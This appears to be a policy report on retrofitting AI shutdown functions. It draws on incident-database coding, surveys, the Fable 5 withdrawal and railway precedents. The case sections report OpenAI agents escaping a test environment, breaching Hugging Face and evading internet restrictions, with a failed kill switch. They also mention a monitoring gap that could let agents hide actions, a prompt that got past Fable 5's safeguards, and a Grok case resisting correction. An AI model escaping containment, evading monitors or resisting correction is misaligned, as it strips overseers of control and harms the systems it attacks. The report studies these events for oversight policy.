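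The savings may also come only after the duty takes effect. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore suggest an "automatability trigger", a clause under which a rule takes effect only once AI can do the compliance work below a stated price. In their example, a rule requiring tests of whether a model could help someone engineer a pathogen would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce finds that a tool is available for no more than $10,000 per evaluation, with error rates of no more than 1 per cent. Such a trigger would protect small firms better than a revenue threshold, because it limits the cost for every firm the rule covers. Software companies would also know that there will be a market for compliance tools.

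They acknowledge that dangerous capabilities might arrive before the tools, in which case the rule would start too late. Delaying a shutdown mandate would also increase the number of systems that need a retrofit, because firms would keep putting systems into use without the function until the rule took effect. A lawmaker could reduce this problem by applying the duty to new systems at once, since a stop function is usually cheapest to include during design, and reserving the trigger for systems already in use.

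## Incident records and surveys: how often deployed systems could be stopped

A retrofit is worth its cost only if harmful systems have kept running because nobody had the means to stop them. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI-related harms and near harms maintained by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. He found that most of the harmful systems in it were not stopped, although the technical means to stop them usually existed. Those means were missing more often for self-driving cars, robots and other autonomous systems.

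### How Perez coded the incidents

Perez used the database as of May 2026, when it held 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He developed his coding rules on 80 of them and applied the rules to the other 1,400. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the first round of coding. Each read the database's summary of an incident and up to eight reports about it, without seeing the other's answers.

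The models first excluded 187 incidents in which they classified AI as not central to the harm, leaving 1,213. For each of these, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Feasibility had four categories: a stop was available and used, available but unused, possible but absent, or impossible even in principle. "Available" meant that someone could have activated the stop, with a switch or through a legal power. If a stop was absent, the models also recorded whether the technology or the legal authority was missing.

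Perez fixed the coding rules before the models coded any of the 1,400 incidents. He registered a procedure for settling disagreements after seeing those in a preview of 200 incidents, but before applying it to the whole set. This is less strict than registering everything at the start, but it prevented him from changing the procedure once he knew the totals. He settled some disagreements himself and others by six fixed rules. For the rest, he used a convention that worked against his own argument. For example, he counted a stop if only one model coded a stop.

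### What stopped the systems, and what could have

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing its product. Government agencies or executives ordered 58 and courts ordered 41, while platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Only 32 stops came from a real-time technical cutoff inside the system.

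Perez's categories mostly record who or what brought about the stop, so the low number of technical cutoffs doesn't mean that technical controls were unimportant. For example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launching it in 2016. Perez counted this as a private decision, but the company still needed a way to take Tay offline.

The 80 per cent figure also does not measure how often AI failures in general go unstopped. The database can include near harms, but as Perez points out, people are less likely to report a failure that someone quietly stopped in time. Public harms such as deepfakes are probably overrepresented for the same reason. The median incident dates from 2024, before many of today's commercial agents existed.

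The definition of a stop is also hard to apply. Perez did not count a withdrawal after the harm was complete, so he recorded no stop when a security robot ran into a child at a Silicon Valley shopping mall, even though the mall took its robots out of service within days. But he did count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. The two models gave the same answer on what, if anything, had stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents. Among the 677 incidents that both models had coded identically throughout, the share without a stop was 82.6 per cent, so differences between the models' answers do not explain the result.

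In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but absent. Of these, 506 lacked legal authority and 126 lacked the technology. The 126 incidents are the important ones for a retrofit, and they make up 13 per cent of the incidents without a stop. In the remaining 87 per cent, by this coding, the technical means already existed.

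### The rule for AI-generated content

The split between legal and technical gaps depends heavily on one coding rule. The models had to classify the gap as legal when the harm came from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as a deepfake. Perez reasoned that such cases mainly lacked a duty to remove the content and a remedy that worked across borders.

Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Perez tested its effect on the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement. Legal cases make up 80 per cent of the 632 gaps. Reclassifying the 78 would reduce that share to 77 per cent if a stop had been available but unused in those cases, or to 68 per cent if the technology had been missing. A harsher test, treating all 249 cases as technical, would reduce the share to 41 per cent and reverse the headline finding.

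Even so, few of those cases would strengthen the argument for retrofits. The missing technology is a reliable way to screen content before publication, which Perez's coding rules describe as infeasible, and a shutdown function would not provide it. Removing a deepfake also does not stop the system that made it, which may be a downloaded model that its developer can no longer reach. This distinction may be why the coding found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle.

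### Agentic systems and physical harm

Perez also sorted the 632 gaps by type of harm. Legal authority was the missing element in 92 per cent of cases of economic harm, 90 per cent of societal harm and 83 per cent of informational harm. For physical harm, by contrast, technology was missing in 51 cases and legal authority in only 13.

The results varied just as much with the system's autonomy. Perez classed a system as agentic if it pursued an objective over several steps and acted on the world with little human supervision. This definition is broader than the usual meaning of "software agent" because it includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. An assistive system helps a human make a decision. The table shows the outcomes for all 1,213 incidents. Perez gives the figures in the two rows on missing elements, and the numbers of stops and unused stops are calculated from his percentages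 and totals.

| Outcome | Non-agentic | Assistive | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone or something stopped the system | 155 | 48 | 38 |
| A stop was available but nobody used it | 190 | 103 | 47 |
| Legal authority was missing | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| Technology was missing | 71 | 25 | 30 |
| All incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |

The technology to stop the system was missing in a quarter of the agentic incidents, compared with 8 per cent of the non-agentic ones. But agentic systems were also stopped most often, at a rate of 32 per cent compared with 18 per cent for non-agentic systems. Perez cannot tell whether this is because institutions are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous. The most common outcome for an agentic system was that someone could have stopped it but did not.

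The 30 technical gaps among agentic systems involved 15 vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system. The six software-agent incidents are far too few to estimate how often the agents firms now use lack a shutdown function.

A technical gap also need not mean that the system had no off switch. Perez's two main examples are the mall robot and a Tesla whose driver died in 2016 when Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, drove it under a white trailer. The cameras had not distinguished the trailer from the bright sky. Neither machine could recognise the hazard in time, and a stop button would not have fixed that.

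Chatbots and similar systems account for another 18 of the 51 technical gaps in cases of physical harm, mostly involving self-harm or medical advice. The provider of a hosted chatbot can already make it refuse to answer, so the provider probably lacked a reliable way to identify a dangerous conversation. A mandate that only required a faster stop command would have done little in these cases. Better detection would have helped more, as in the earlier example of the purchasing agents.

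The record contains very little evidence of systems resisting a stop. Perez found two cases. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. But his data end in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment.

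### Why the two results support different remedies

If the usual obstacle to stopping a system is a lack of legal authority, lawmakers can give an agency or court the power to order a stop, and many firms will have little to build. Perez's example is COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but neither the courts that heard challenges to it nor any other body halted its use, and retrofitting a shutdown function would not have changed that.

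An order to stop a vehicle or robot works only if the machine can stop safely, and an existing system that can't would first need a retrofit. Perez therefore recommends both a power to order stops and a duty to maintain the technical capacity for them.

H.R. 9917 combines these two remedies, but its size and revenue tests would probably exclude many of the machines in which Perez found technical gaps.

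Neither remedy directly addresses the 340 incidents in which someone could have stopped the system but did not. A legal duty to act might help in some of them. In others, the people in charge may not have known about the harm, or may have decided the system was worth keeping.

### How reliable the breakdown is

The figures for agentic systems are less reliable than the overall figures. The two models agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 per cent of incidents. Cohen's kappa was 0.32, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Perez notes that kappa tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category.

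The main difficulty was telling an unused stop from an absent one. If a company could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so, one coder might say that a stop was available and another that legal authority was missing. The models disagreed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents where no stop was used. Perez recorded an unused stop when no other rule applied, so the count of 340 unused stops may be too high. The distinction matters a great deal for deciding whether the law needs new powers, but much less for retrofits, because the company in the example had the technical means to stop its system on either reading.

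The distinction between legal and technical gaps is more important for retrofits, but there is no measure of how well the models agreed on it because Perez recorded it only for the final answers. The models were also less consistent in judging a system's autonomy and the type of harm than in identifying what had stopped the system. Where they disagreed about incidents involving agentic systems or physical harm, Perez decided himself. The breakdown therefore depends, in many of the difficult cases, on the judgment of one person who was also testing his own theory.

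Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding in five, so their agreement does not prove that they were right. He had chosen difficult or serious cases, so the error rate for the whole set is probably lower than one in five, but he cannot say what it is.

Finally, Perez had not registered the breakdown as a hypothesis. He treats it as exploratory, meaning that he noticed the pattern after collecting the data and that someone should test it on new incidents. Technical gaps probably do outnumber legal ones among agentic systems, because Perez would have to have misclassified at least 13 of the 30 technical cases for the reverse to be true. The exact proportions are much less certain.

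### Stop controls in commercial agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audited 30 prominent agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025, which provides more evidence about software agents than six incidents can. The sample included 12 chat applications (such as Claude Code), 5 agents that operate a browser or device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents.

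Twenty of the 30 systems had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none, even though they act autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Some of the other six may be chat assistants, which have less need for a separate stop control because they perform one set of actions and then wait for the user.

Staufer and colleagues worked from public information and did not test the controls. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. Some agents may therefore have a stop control that is not documented, and some documented controls may not work, as Khan's tests of cancel commands showed.

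Many of the controls are also limited. The only options on some business platforms are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, so a company with one faulty agent among fifty would have to leave it running or stop all fifty. With some browser agents, including Perplexity's Comet, users who have given an instruction cannot easily intervene until the agent has finished.

Ten of the 30 agents provide detailed records of their actions, but 12 offer no usage monitoring or only notify users who reach a usage limit. A deployer may therefore have a working stop control but too little information to decide when to use it.

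These are mostly controls for the user or the deployer, so the results do not show whether a provider could stop every copy of an agent at once, as a regulator might want. Nearly all the agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the developers of those models could probably halt most of the 30 agents, but doing so might also disable many unrelated products.

The index leaves out agents that companies built for internal use and those made for a single field, such as legal analysis. In-house agents may well be the hardest to retrofit, because their makers have had no customers asking for documentation or controls.

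### Surveys of organisations

Surveys could fill this gap, but the existing ones are weak. No official survey appears to have asked organisations how quickly they can halt their AI systems. The largest poll comes from ISACA (2026), a professional association for people in IT audit, security and related fields. It asked more than 3,400 of them how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident. Fifty-six per cent did not know, 32 per cent said within 60 minutes, and 7 per cent said it would take longer. So about four in five of those who gave a time said an hour or less.

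A "do not know" answer is a poor measure of what an organisation can do, because an auditor may not know how quickly the engineers could stop a system. The question also covered AI systems in general, and halting a chatbot that staff use for drafting is very different from halting an agent that makes payments.

In a European release on the same poll, ISACA (2026) reported that 21 per cent of 681 respondents said they could halt a system within half an hour and 59 per cent did not know how long it would take. ISACA suggested that in most organisations a faulty system could run unchecked for more than half an hour, but the answers do not support this, because the 59 per cent gave no time.

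The questions about procedures are more useful, since an auditor ought to know whether a procedure exists. In ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* (2026), only 12 per cent of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that 39 per cent did not know whether their organisation had one. ISACA offers training and credentials in AI audit and security, so it has some interest in finding organisations unprepared.

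Kiteworks, which sells software for exchanging sensitive data, has a more direct commercial interest. Its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) surveyed 459 people and found that 30 per cent of organisations had formally deployed an AI kill switch, while 64 per cent had AI in production. At most, then, about 47 per cent of organisations with AI in production had a switch. According to ITPro, the firm also reported that 79 per cent had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

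An earlier Kiteworks survey of 225 people, *Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2025), put the share with a kill switch at 40 per cent. The later figure is probably lower because Kiteworks asked different people or because "formally deployed" set a stricter standard, since firms are unlikely to have removed their switches in the following months. Kiteworks' *AI Readiness Score of 16 Out of 100* (2026) recommends testing a kill switch. It also recommends consolidating the platforms that organisations use to exchange sensitive data, and Kiteworks sells this kind of product.

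Only a minority of firms appear to have tested a shutdown procedure, about 12 per cent in ISACA's poll and 21 per cent in Kiteworks' survey. This is plausible, but neither organisation checked the answers by asking a firm to stop a system and timing it.

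## Case reports: what happened when AI services were stopped

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison timed the shutdown of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model. After Anthropic announced the withdrawal, he ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. Willison (2026) logged the last reply at 9:57 pm Eastern time. The next request, at 9:59, returned an error message with instructions to use an older model, Opus 4.8.

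### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released two versions of the same model three days earlier. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon took this finding to the administration on the night of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning.

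Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. According to a Swedish summary, Omni's *Källa*, White House sources told Politico that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a full day and refused to act until he saw evidence. The two sides may be counting from different conversations. All these sources are anonymous and have an interest in how the story is told. If there was a 90-minute deadline, Fable 5 was still running when it expired at 2:30 pm.

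Anthropic received the written order later, at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The government has not published the directive, and Perez notes that its legal basis remains unstated.

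Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. According to Willison's log, he lost access 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. He tested only one account, but Axios also reports that users lost access by about 10 pm. The interval includes much more than engineering, since Anthropic's executives were still arguing with the administration after they learned of the export rules. It covers both the time to decide and the time for the command to spread (*T₂* and *T₃* in the purchasing example), and nobody outside the company can separate the two. Willison's last successful test and first failed one were about a minute apart, which suggests that the cutoff was abrupt, at least for him.

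### A stop broader than the order

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company went further because the order took effect immediately and it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

Users are hard to filter by nationality. A provider can estimate where a request comes from, but location would misclassify a French engineer in Chicago and an American in Paris. Business accounts are harder still, because one account may serve thousands of employees whose nationality the provider has never checked. Anthropic could presumably suspend any account, but it didn't know which ones to suspend. The account-level control in H.R. 9917 would not have solved this unless the government had also supplied a list of accounts.

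Someone would therefore have to collect users' nationalities in advance. Greenberg Traurig's legal note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. A deployer that already checks its employees' papers could confirm their nationality to the provider, which might let the provider keep that customer connected during a similar order. But for consumer accounts, the provider would have to ask everyone for proof of citizenship in case of an order that may never come, and the next order might depend on something else, such as a user's profession or the type of question asked.

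Anthropic had two coarser controls that worked. It could stop a single model, so its other models stayed available throughout. It could also choose which organisations had access, as it did two weeks later when it restored Mythos 5 to some American customers. An order that specified models or organisations would have been much easier to carry out narrowly.

The breadth of the stop also matters because the reason for it was disputed. Anthropic says that in its tests several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small, older Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's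 contents. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access itself. The government disclosed no specific finding, so outsiders cannot tell whether the shutdown prevented any harm.

### How the models came back

The restoration took longer than the withdrawal and came in stages. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide on its own services the next day. Customers who reached the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer, with no timeline more specific than "as quickly as possible". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the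 outcome as a fragile truce. For users of Anthropic's own services, the interruption lasted just over 18 days.

Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Anthropic concedes that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A deployer that had built a coding tool on Fable 5 would have had to retest the tool before relying on it, because some requests would now go to a weaker model.

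Perez uses the term "structured reopening" for a restart that depends on evidence, and observes that existing laws on stopping AI barely cover restarting it. This gap can harm a customer as much as the stop itself. Anthropic said on 12 June that it was working to restore access as soon as possible, but it could not give a date. Its customers had to choose between waiting and rebuilding their work around another model without knowing whether the outage would last a day or a year.

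### The Hugging Face intrusion

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face itself stopped them. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, detected the compromise by connecting several alerts, according to SecurityBrief UK. Staff then closed the paths the agents had used to enter, removed their foothold from the affected groups of machines, rebuilt the compromised machines and revoked credentials.

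Hugging Face applied all these measures to its own equipment, so it needed no legal authority over the agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the attacker only as "an autonomous AI agent system". The company used its own AI agents to reconstruct the events from a log of more than 17,000 entries. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI identified its models as the source on 21 July. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the incident mainly to one unreleased research model.

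The exact length of the attack is less certain. Fortune (2026) published a timeline in late July that runs from 9 to 13 July, but Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected the duration it had given.

This kind of defence protects only the organisation that uses it. Hugging Face could lock the agents out but could not stop them from trying another target. Only their operator could do that, so identifying the operator sooner would have helped. If agents carried an identifier naming their operator, as the Stop Rogue AI Act's guidance on verifying who built an agent might encourage, a victim could telephone the operator within minutes. But agents that have escaped a test environment are unlikely to present one, so it is more dependable for developers to check their own records as soon as anyone reports an attack by unknown agents.

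Experts told Fortune (2026) in August that OpenAI's investigation probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing. The company paused some of its training for two weeks but continued research in other areas and work on customer products. It expected its new security controls to add an average of 20 per cent to the computing needed for some aspects of training.

### OpenAI's September pause

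Despite the new controls, another incident occurred on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. An automatic switch then failed to trigger. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

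The retailer in the earlier example lost most of its time to slow detection. OpenAI detected the problem quickly but lost time afterwards because an automatic step it relied on did not work. A shutdown function that nobody has triggered under realistic conditions can easily fail in this way, and a firm may not find out until it needs the function.

| Event | Clock starts | Clock stops | Elapsed time |
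|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, from the reported telephone demand | 1 pm | 9:59 pm, first refused request | About 9 hours |
| Fable 5, from the written order | 5:21 pm | 9:59 pm, first refused request | 4 hours 38 minutes |
| OpenAI's training run | Alert | Staff stop the run | 2 hours 30 minutes |

Most respondents who gave a time in ISACA's poll said that stopping an AI system would take an hour or less. Two of the best-resourced AI developers in the world took longer, for reasons that had little to do with how quickly the shutdown command worked. The respondents may well have been thinking only of the time the command takes.

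After stopping the run, OpenAI paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, a decision it announced on 25 September. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts this as the company's second development pause in three months. Qianlong reports that the pause covered only internal work and left ChatGPT and the public API running. OpenAI's later statement that it had resumed "internal inference" is consistent with that report, although the wording of the original announcement could be read to include customers' agents.

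The pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts its length at 11 days, counting from the incident itself. Before resuming, OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to attack its own system in search of others. Teams of AI agents carried out the attacks and found previously unknown flaws in both outside software and OpenAI's own services. The company repaired these, barred the models in training from the internet, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. This is one of the few known cases of a firm upgrading a shutdown function under pressure, and it took less than two weeks. OpenAI has not said what it changed in the upgrade or what it cost. It had also stopped most of the work that the function was meant to control, an option that a bank with a live payment agent wouldn't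 have.

Outsiders had little chance to check whether OpenAI had met its conditions. On 23 October, the company disclosed that it had resumed training three weeks earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported the results of a pilot review conducted earlier that year. One of the weaknesses they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

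### Measuring what users lose: the Italian ban

None of the 2026 cases has produced a measurement of what users lost, but an older interruption has. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. The block was possible because the order applied to people by location, so OpenAI could refuse requests from Italian internet addresses without knowing anyone's nationality.

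Because the ban was sudden and affected only Italy, it worked much like an experiment. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) collected hourly data on the work that more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries posted to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing the change in Italian programmers' output with the change elsewhere over the same period. If Italian output falls by more, the ban is the most likely cause, provided that output in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

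A study of Italy's ChatGPT ban found that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two business days and then recovered. The use of tools for getting around blocks also rose, according to data on web searches and on Tor, a network that conceals a user's location. Some of the programmers had therefore probably regained access to ChatGPT, so the recovery doesn't prove that they had learned to work without it.

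The same two economists later studied a larger sample. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and looked at the quality of their code as well as the quantity. Less experienced users in Italy produced more and better work in the short term after the ban, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. These mixed results make the 50 per cent figure hard to use as a general estimate of the loss from stopping an AI service. It may fairly describe two disrupted days for one group of professionals, but it is a poor guide to the effect on the average user.

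Both studies are also dated, because the way people use AI has changed. In early 2023, programmers typically asked ChatGPT a question and copied what they needed from the answer. A firm that now has an agent writing and testing code overnight would lose the work itself if the agent stopped, and the staff who used to do it may have moved to other jobs. On the other hand, the Italian order applied only to ChatGPT, and a similar order today would leave users with far more substitutes.

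### Why outages are a poor guide to a long shutdown

Ordinary outages are another source of evidence, because they happen without warning and at times that have little to do with how busy users are. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors relied on it. Stock trading volume fell while the service was down, and it fell further for companies that had just released news. This suggests that at least some investors did not immediately switch to another tool or read the news themselves. But trading volume measures activity, so the drop doesn't show whether investors lost money.

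Multiplying the daily loss in an outage by the length of a shutdown can overestimate or underestimate the total loss. Suppose (the dollar figures are invented) that a software firm loses $8,000 on each of the first two days after its AI supplier stops, while its engineers move to another model, and $1,000 a day after that because the replacement is slightly worse. Over 18 days, the length of the Fable 5 withdrawal, it loses $32,000. Multiplying the first day's loss by 18 would give $144,000, which is too high because most of the early loss is the one-time cost of switching. The Italian programmers' quick recovery fits this pattern.

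Suppose a clinic uses AI to summarise patient records and has three days' worth of summaries ready. An outage of up to three days costs it nothing, but from the fourth day it has to pay temporary staff $4,000 a day. An 18-day outage would therefore cost $60,000, though an estimate based on a one-day outage would be zero. Short outages also understate the cost of longer ones because people can postpone work for an afternoon and make it up the next day.

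The clinic's situation is probably more worrying for lawmakers, since the harm appears only after any reserve runs out. Long shutdowns may also affect several suppliers at once. During an ordinary outage at one provider, customers can switch to its competitors, but if a government stopped every model above a certain capability level, the remaining services might not have enough capacity for all the displaced customers. An administration official told Axios that other models did not concern the government because they fell short of Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. A deployer that chose an equally capable model as its fallback could lose access to both under the same policy.

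### Who bears the loss

Customers usually bear most of the loss when a provider stops a service. Standard terms for hosted software commonly let the provider suspend the service to comply with the law or deal with a security threat. They also tend to exclude liability for a customer's lost business, or cap it at about the fees the customer paid over the previous year. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms, but a small one normally accepts the standard ones.

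A deployer that pays its provider $2,000 a month and loses $5,000 in profit for each day without the service (again invented figures) would lose $90,000 in an 18-day suspension, but a refund for those days would be only about $1,200. Even a liability cap of one year's fees would limit its claim to $24,000, and it would receive that only if the provider were liable, which is unlikely when the provider was obeying a government order. Anthropic apologised to its customers in June, but neither of its two statements offered refunds. H.R. 9917 provides no compensation either, so a deployer would probably have to sue the government to recover any of its losses from an order that proved mistaken.

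If the deployer promised its own customers that its service would be available, it may also be liable to them, depending on what the contract says about events beyond its control. Some contracts excuse a failure caused by a government order. Others excuse it only if the firm could not reasonably have prepared for it, and after June 2026 a firm will find it harder to argue that the sudden loss of a model was unforeseeable.

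Fable 5's customers were fairly lucky in this respect. The model had been public for three days, so few of them can have built anything important on it, and the previous model was still running. Anthropic complained of the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but most of those people must have had access to Fable 5 without depending on it. Even so, the error message Willison received recommended Opus 4.8 but did not switch him to it, so an automated program that requested Fable 5 by name would have failed until someone edited it or an existing fallback took over.

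A deployer with no fallback has few options once the service has stopped. Before then, it can ask for a contract that requires the provider to give notice where the law allows, provides credits during a suspension, and lets the deployer leave if the suspension continues. These terms reduce the financial loss, but a hospital still needs a working fallback to keep processing records.

### What so few cases leave open

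All three stops in 2026 involved large technology companies acting on servers they controlled. None involved a hospital's scanner, a fleet of vehicles or an old agent running under an employee's login, which are likely to be harder and more dangerous to shut down. None affected a customer who had relied on the stopped system for years, so a government that ordered the withdrawal of an established model could cause much more disruption than the US government did in June.

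The cases are also not a representative sample. The public knows about Fable 5 because the company and the administration quarrelled openly, and about OpenAI's incidents because the agents reached other people's systems. Neither these cases nor the incident database include quick stops that drew no public attention, so the intervals of two and a half hours or more may be unusually long. An ordinary company, however, might take even longer.

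Economists will find it difficult to repeat the Italian study for the June withdrawal. Kreitmeir and Raschky were able to compare Italy with its neighbours, but Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every country on the same evening, which leaves no unaffected country for comparison. A researcher could instead compare people who had moved to Fable 5 with people who had stayed on Opus 4.8. However, people who adopt a model within three days of its release are not typical users, and they had only three days to come to depend on it.

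## Precedents: stop functions ordered into equipment already in use

Regulators in other industries have required stop functions on equipment already in use, and their records cover far more retrofits than the few AI cases of 2026. Four mandates are worth comparing: train control on American railways, controls on trading software, stop controls on old workplace machines, and locks for stolen smartphones. The trading rules are the closest precedent because they applied to software firms were already running.

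### Railways: from continuous brakes to positive train control

In 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes, operated from the locomotive, so that the engineer of a train "can control its speed" (quoted in Perez). Before that, brakemen on many freight trains walked along the roofs and tightened each car's brake by hand. The Act gave the railways until 1898, and their federal regulator later extended the deadline to August 1900. The Act required the new brakes only on enough cars for the engineer to control the train, and a 1903 amendment set the minimum at half the cars. Railways could therefore run cars with and without continuous brakes in the same train while they fitted the rest.

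Positive train control (PTC) can stop a train when the engineer fails to. A computer on the locomotive receives speed limits, signals and the limits of the track the train may use. It continually calculates the train's stopping distance, warns the crew, and applies the brakes if they do not react in time. Federal accident investigators first recommended such a system about half a century before the railways completed it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Chair DeFazio Statement on Railroads Meeting Deadline for Full PTC Implementation* (2020).

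Congress made positive train control (PTC) compulsory after a commuter train passed a red signal in Los Angeles in September 2008 and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The Rail Safety Improvement Act, which became law five weeks later, required PTC by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or certain toxic materials.

*Positive Train Control* (2013), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, gives the fullest account of the retrofit's early years. The railways had to equip 18,000 locomotives and install 38,000 trackside units that report the position of signals and switches. They also had to install or replace 12,000 signals, modify another 4,900, and upgrade 30 dispatching and back-office systems.

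Almost all the railroads chose an "overlay", which leaves the existing signals in place and adds a separate system that can override the engineer. An overlay was quicker to install than a replacement, and if it failed, trains could continue under the old signals. A gateway around an existing AI agent works the same way, leaving the agent unchanged and stopping it from outside.

### Why train control took twelve years

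By the end of 2012, more than four years after the law passed, the railways had spent $2.8 billion. They had installed about a third of the trackside units but had fully equipped less than 1 per cent of the locomotives that needed upgrades.

The main reason was that much of the technology did not exist when Congress set the deadline. PTC needed more than 20 major components, and in 2013 suppliers were still developing some of them, including the central server that most freight railways would use. Each component also had to work with all the others. One railway told GAO that components behaved differently on the track than in the laboratory, so engineers had to find the fault, correct it and test again. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, demonstrated an earlier system in Michigan in 1996 and took five years to put it into service.

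The railways also depended on one another. American trains often run on another company's track, so a locomotive has to be compatible with the control system of the railway that owns the track. Commuter railways generally had to wait for the freight companies and Amtrak to equip the lines they shared. GAO's 2020 *Positive Train Control* update described this compatibility as a critical step that some railways had yet to complete. At the time, the regulator considered eight railways at risk of missing the final deadline.

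Government caused some of the delay. The Federal Communications Commission asked railways to stop building radio towers that had not gone through environmental review, which rail officials had not foreseen. Commuter railways struggled to buy radio frequencies in large cities. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which had to certify every system, had ten specialists and one supervisor to review safety plans from 37 railways. Each plan was likely to run to hundreds of pages, and the agency expected each review to take six to nine months. If all 37 plans had arrived together and each specialist had reviewed one at a time, the reviews would have taken two to three years.

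The fixed deadline also raised costs. Some railways took locomotives out of service twice, once to begin the installation and again when the software was ready. Developers could face a similar problem under H.R. 9917 because its binding rule would come before the voluntary standards. BNSF, the only large freight railway that expected to finish on time, had worked on PTC before the law and built and tested its system in stages.

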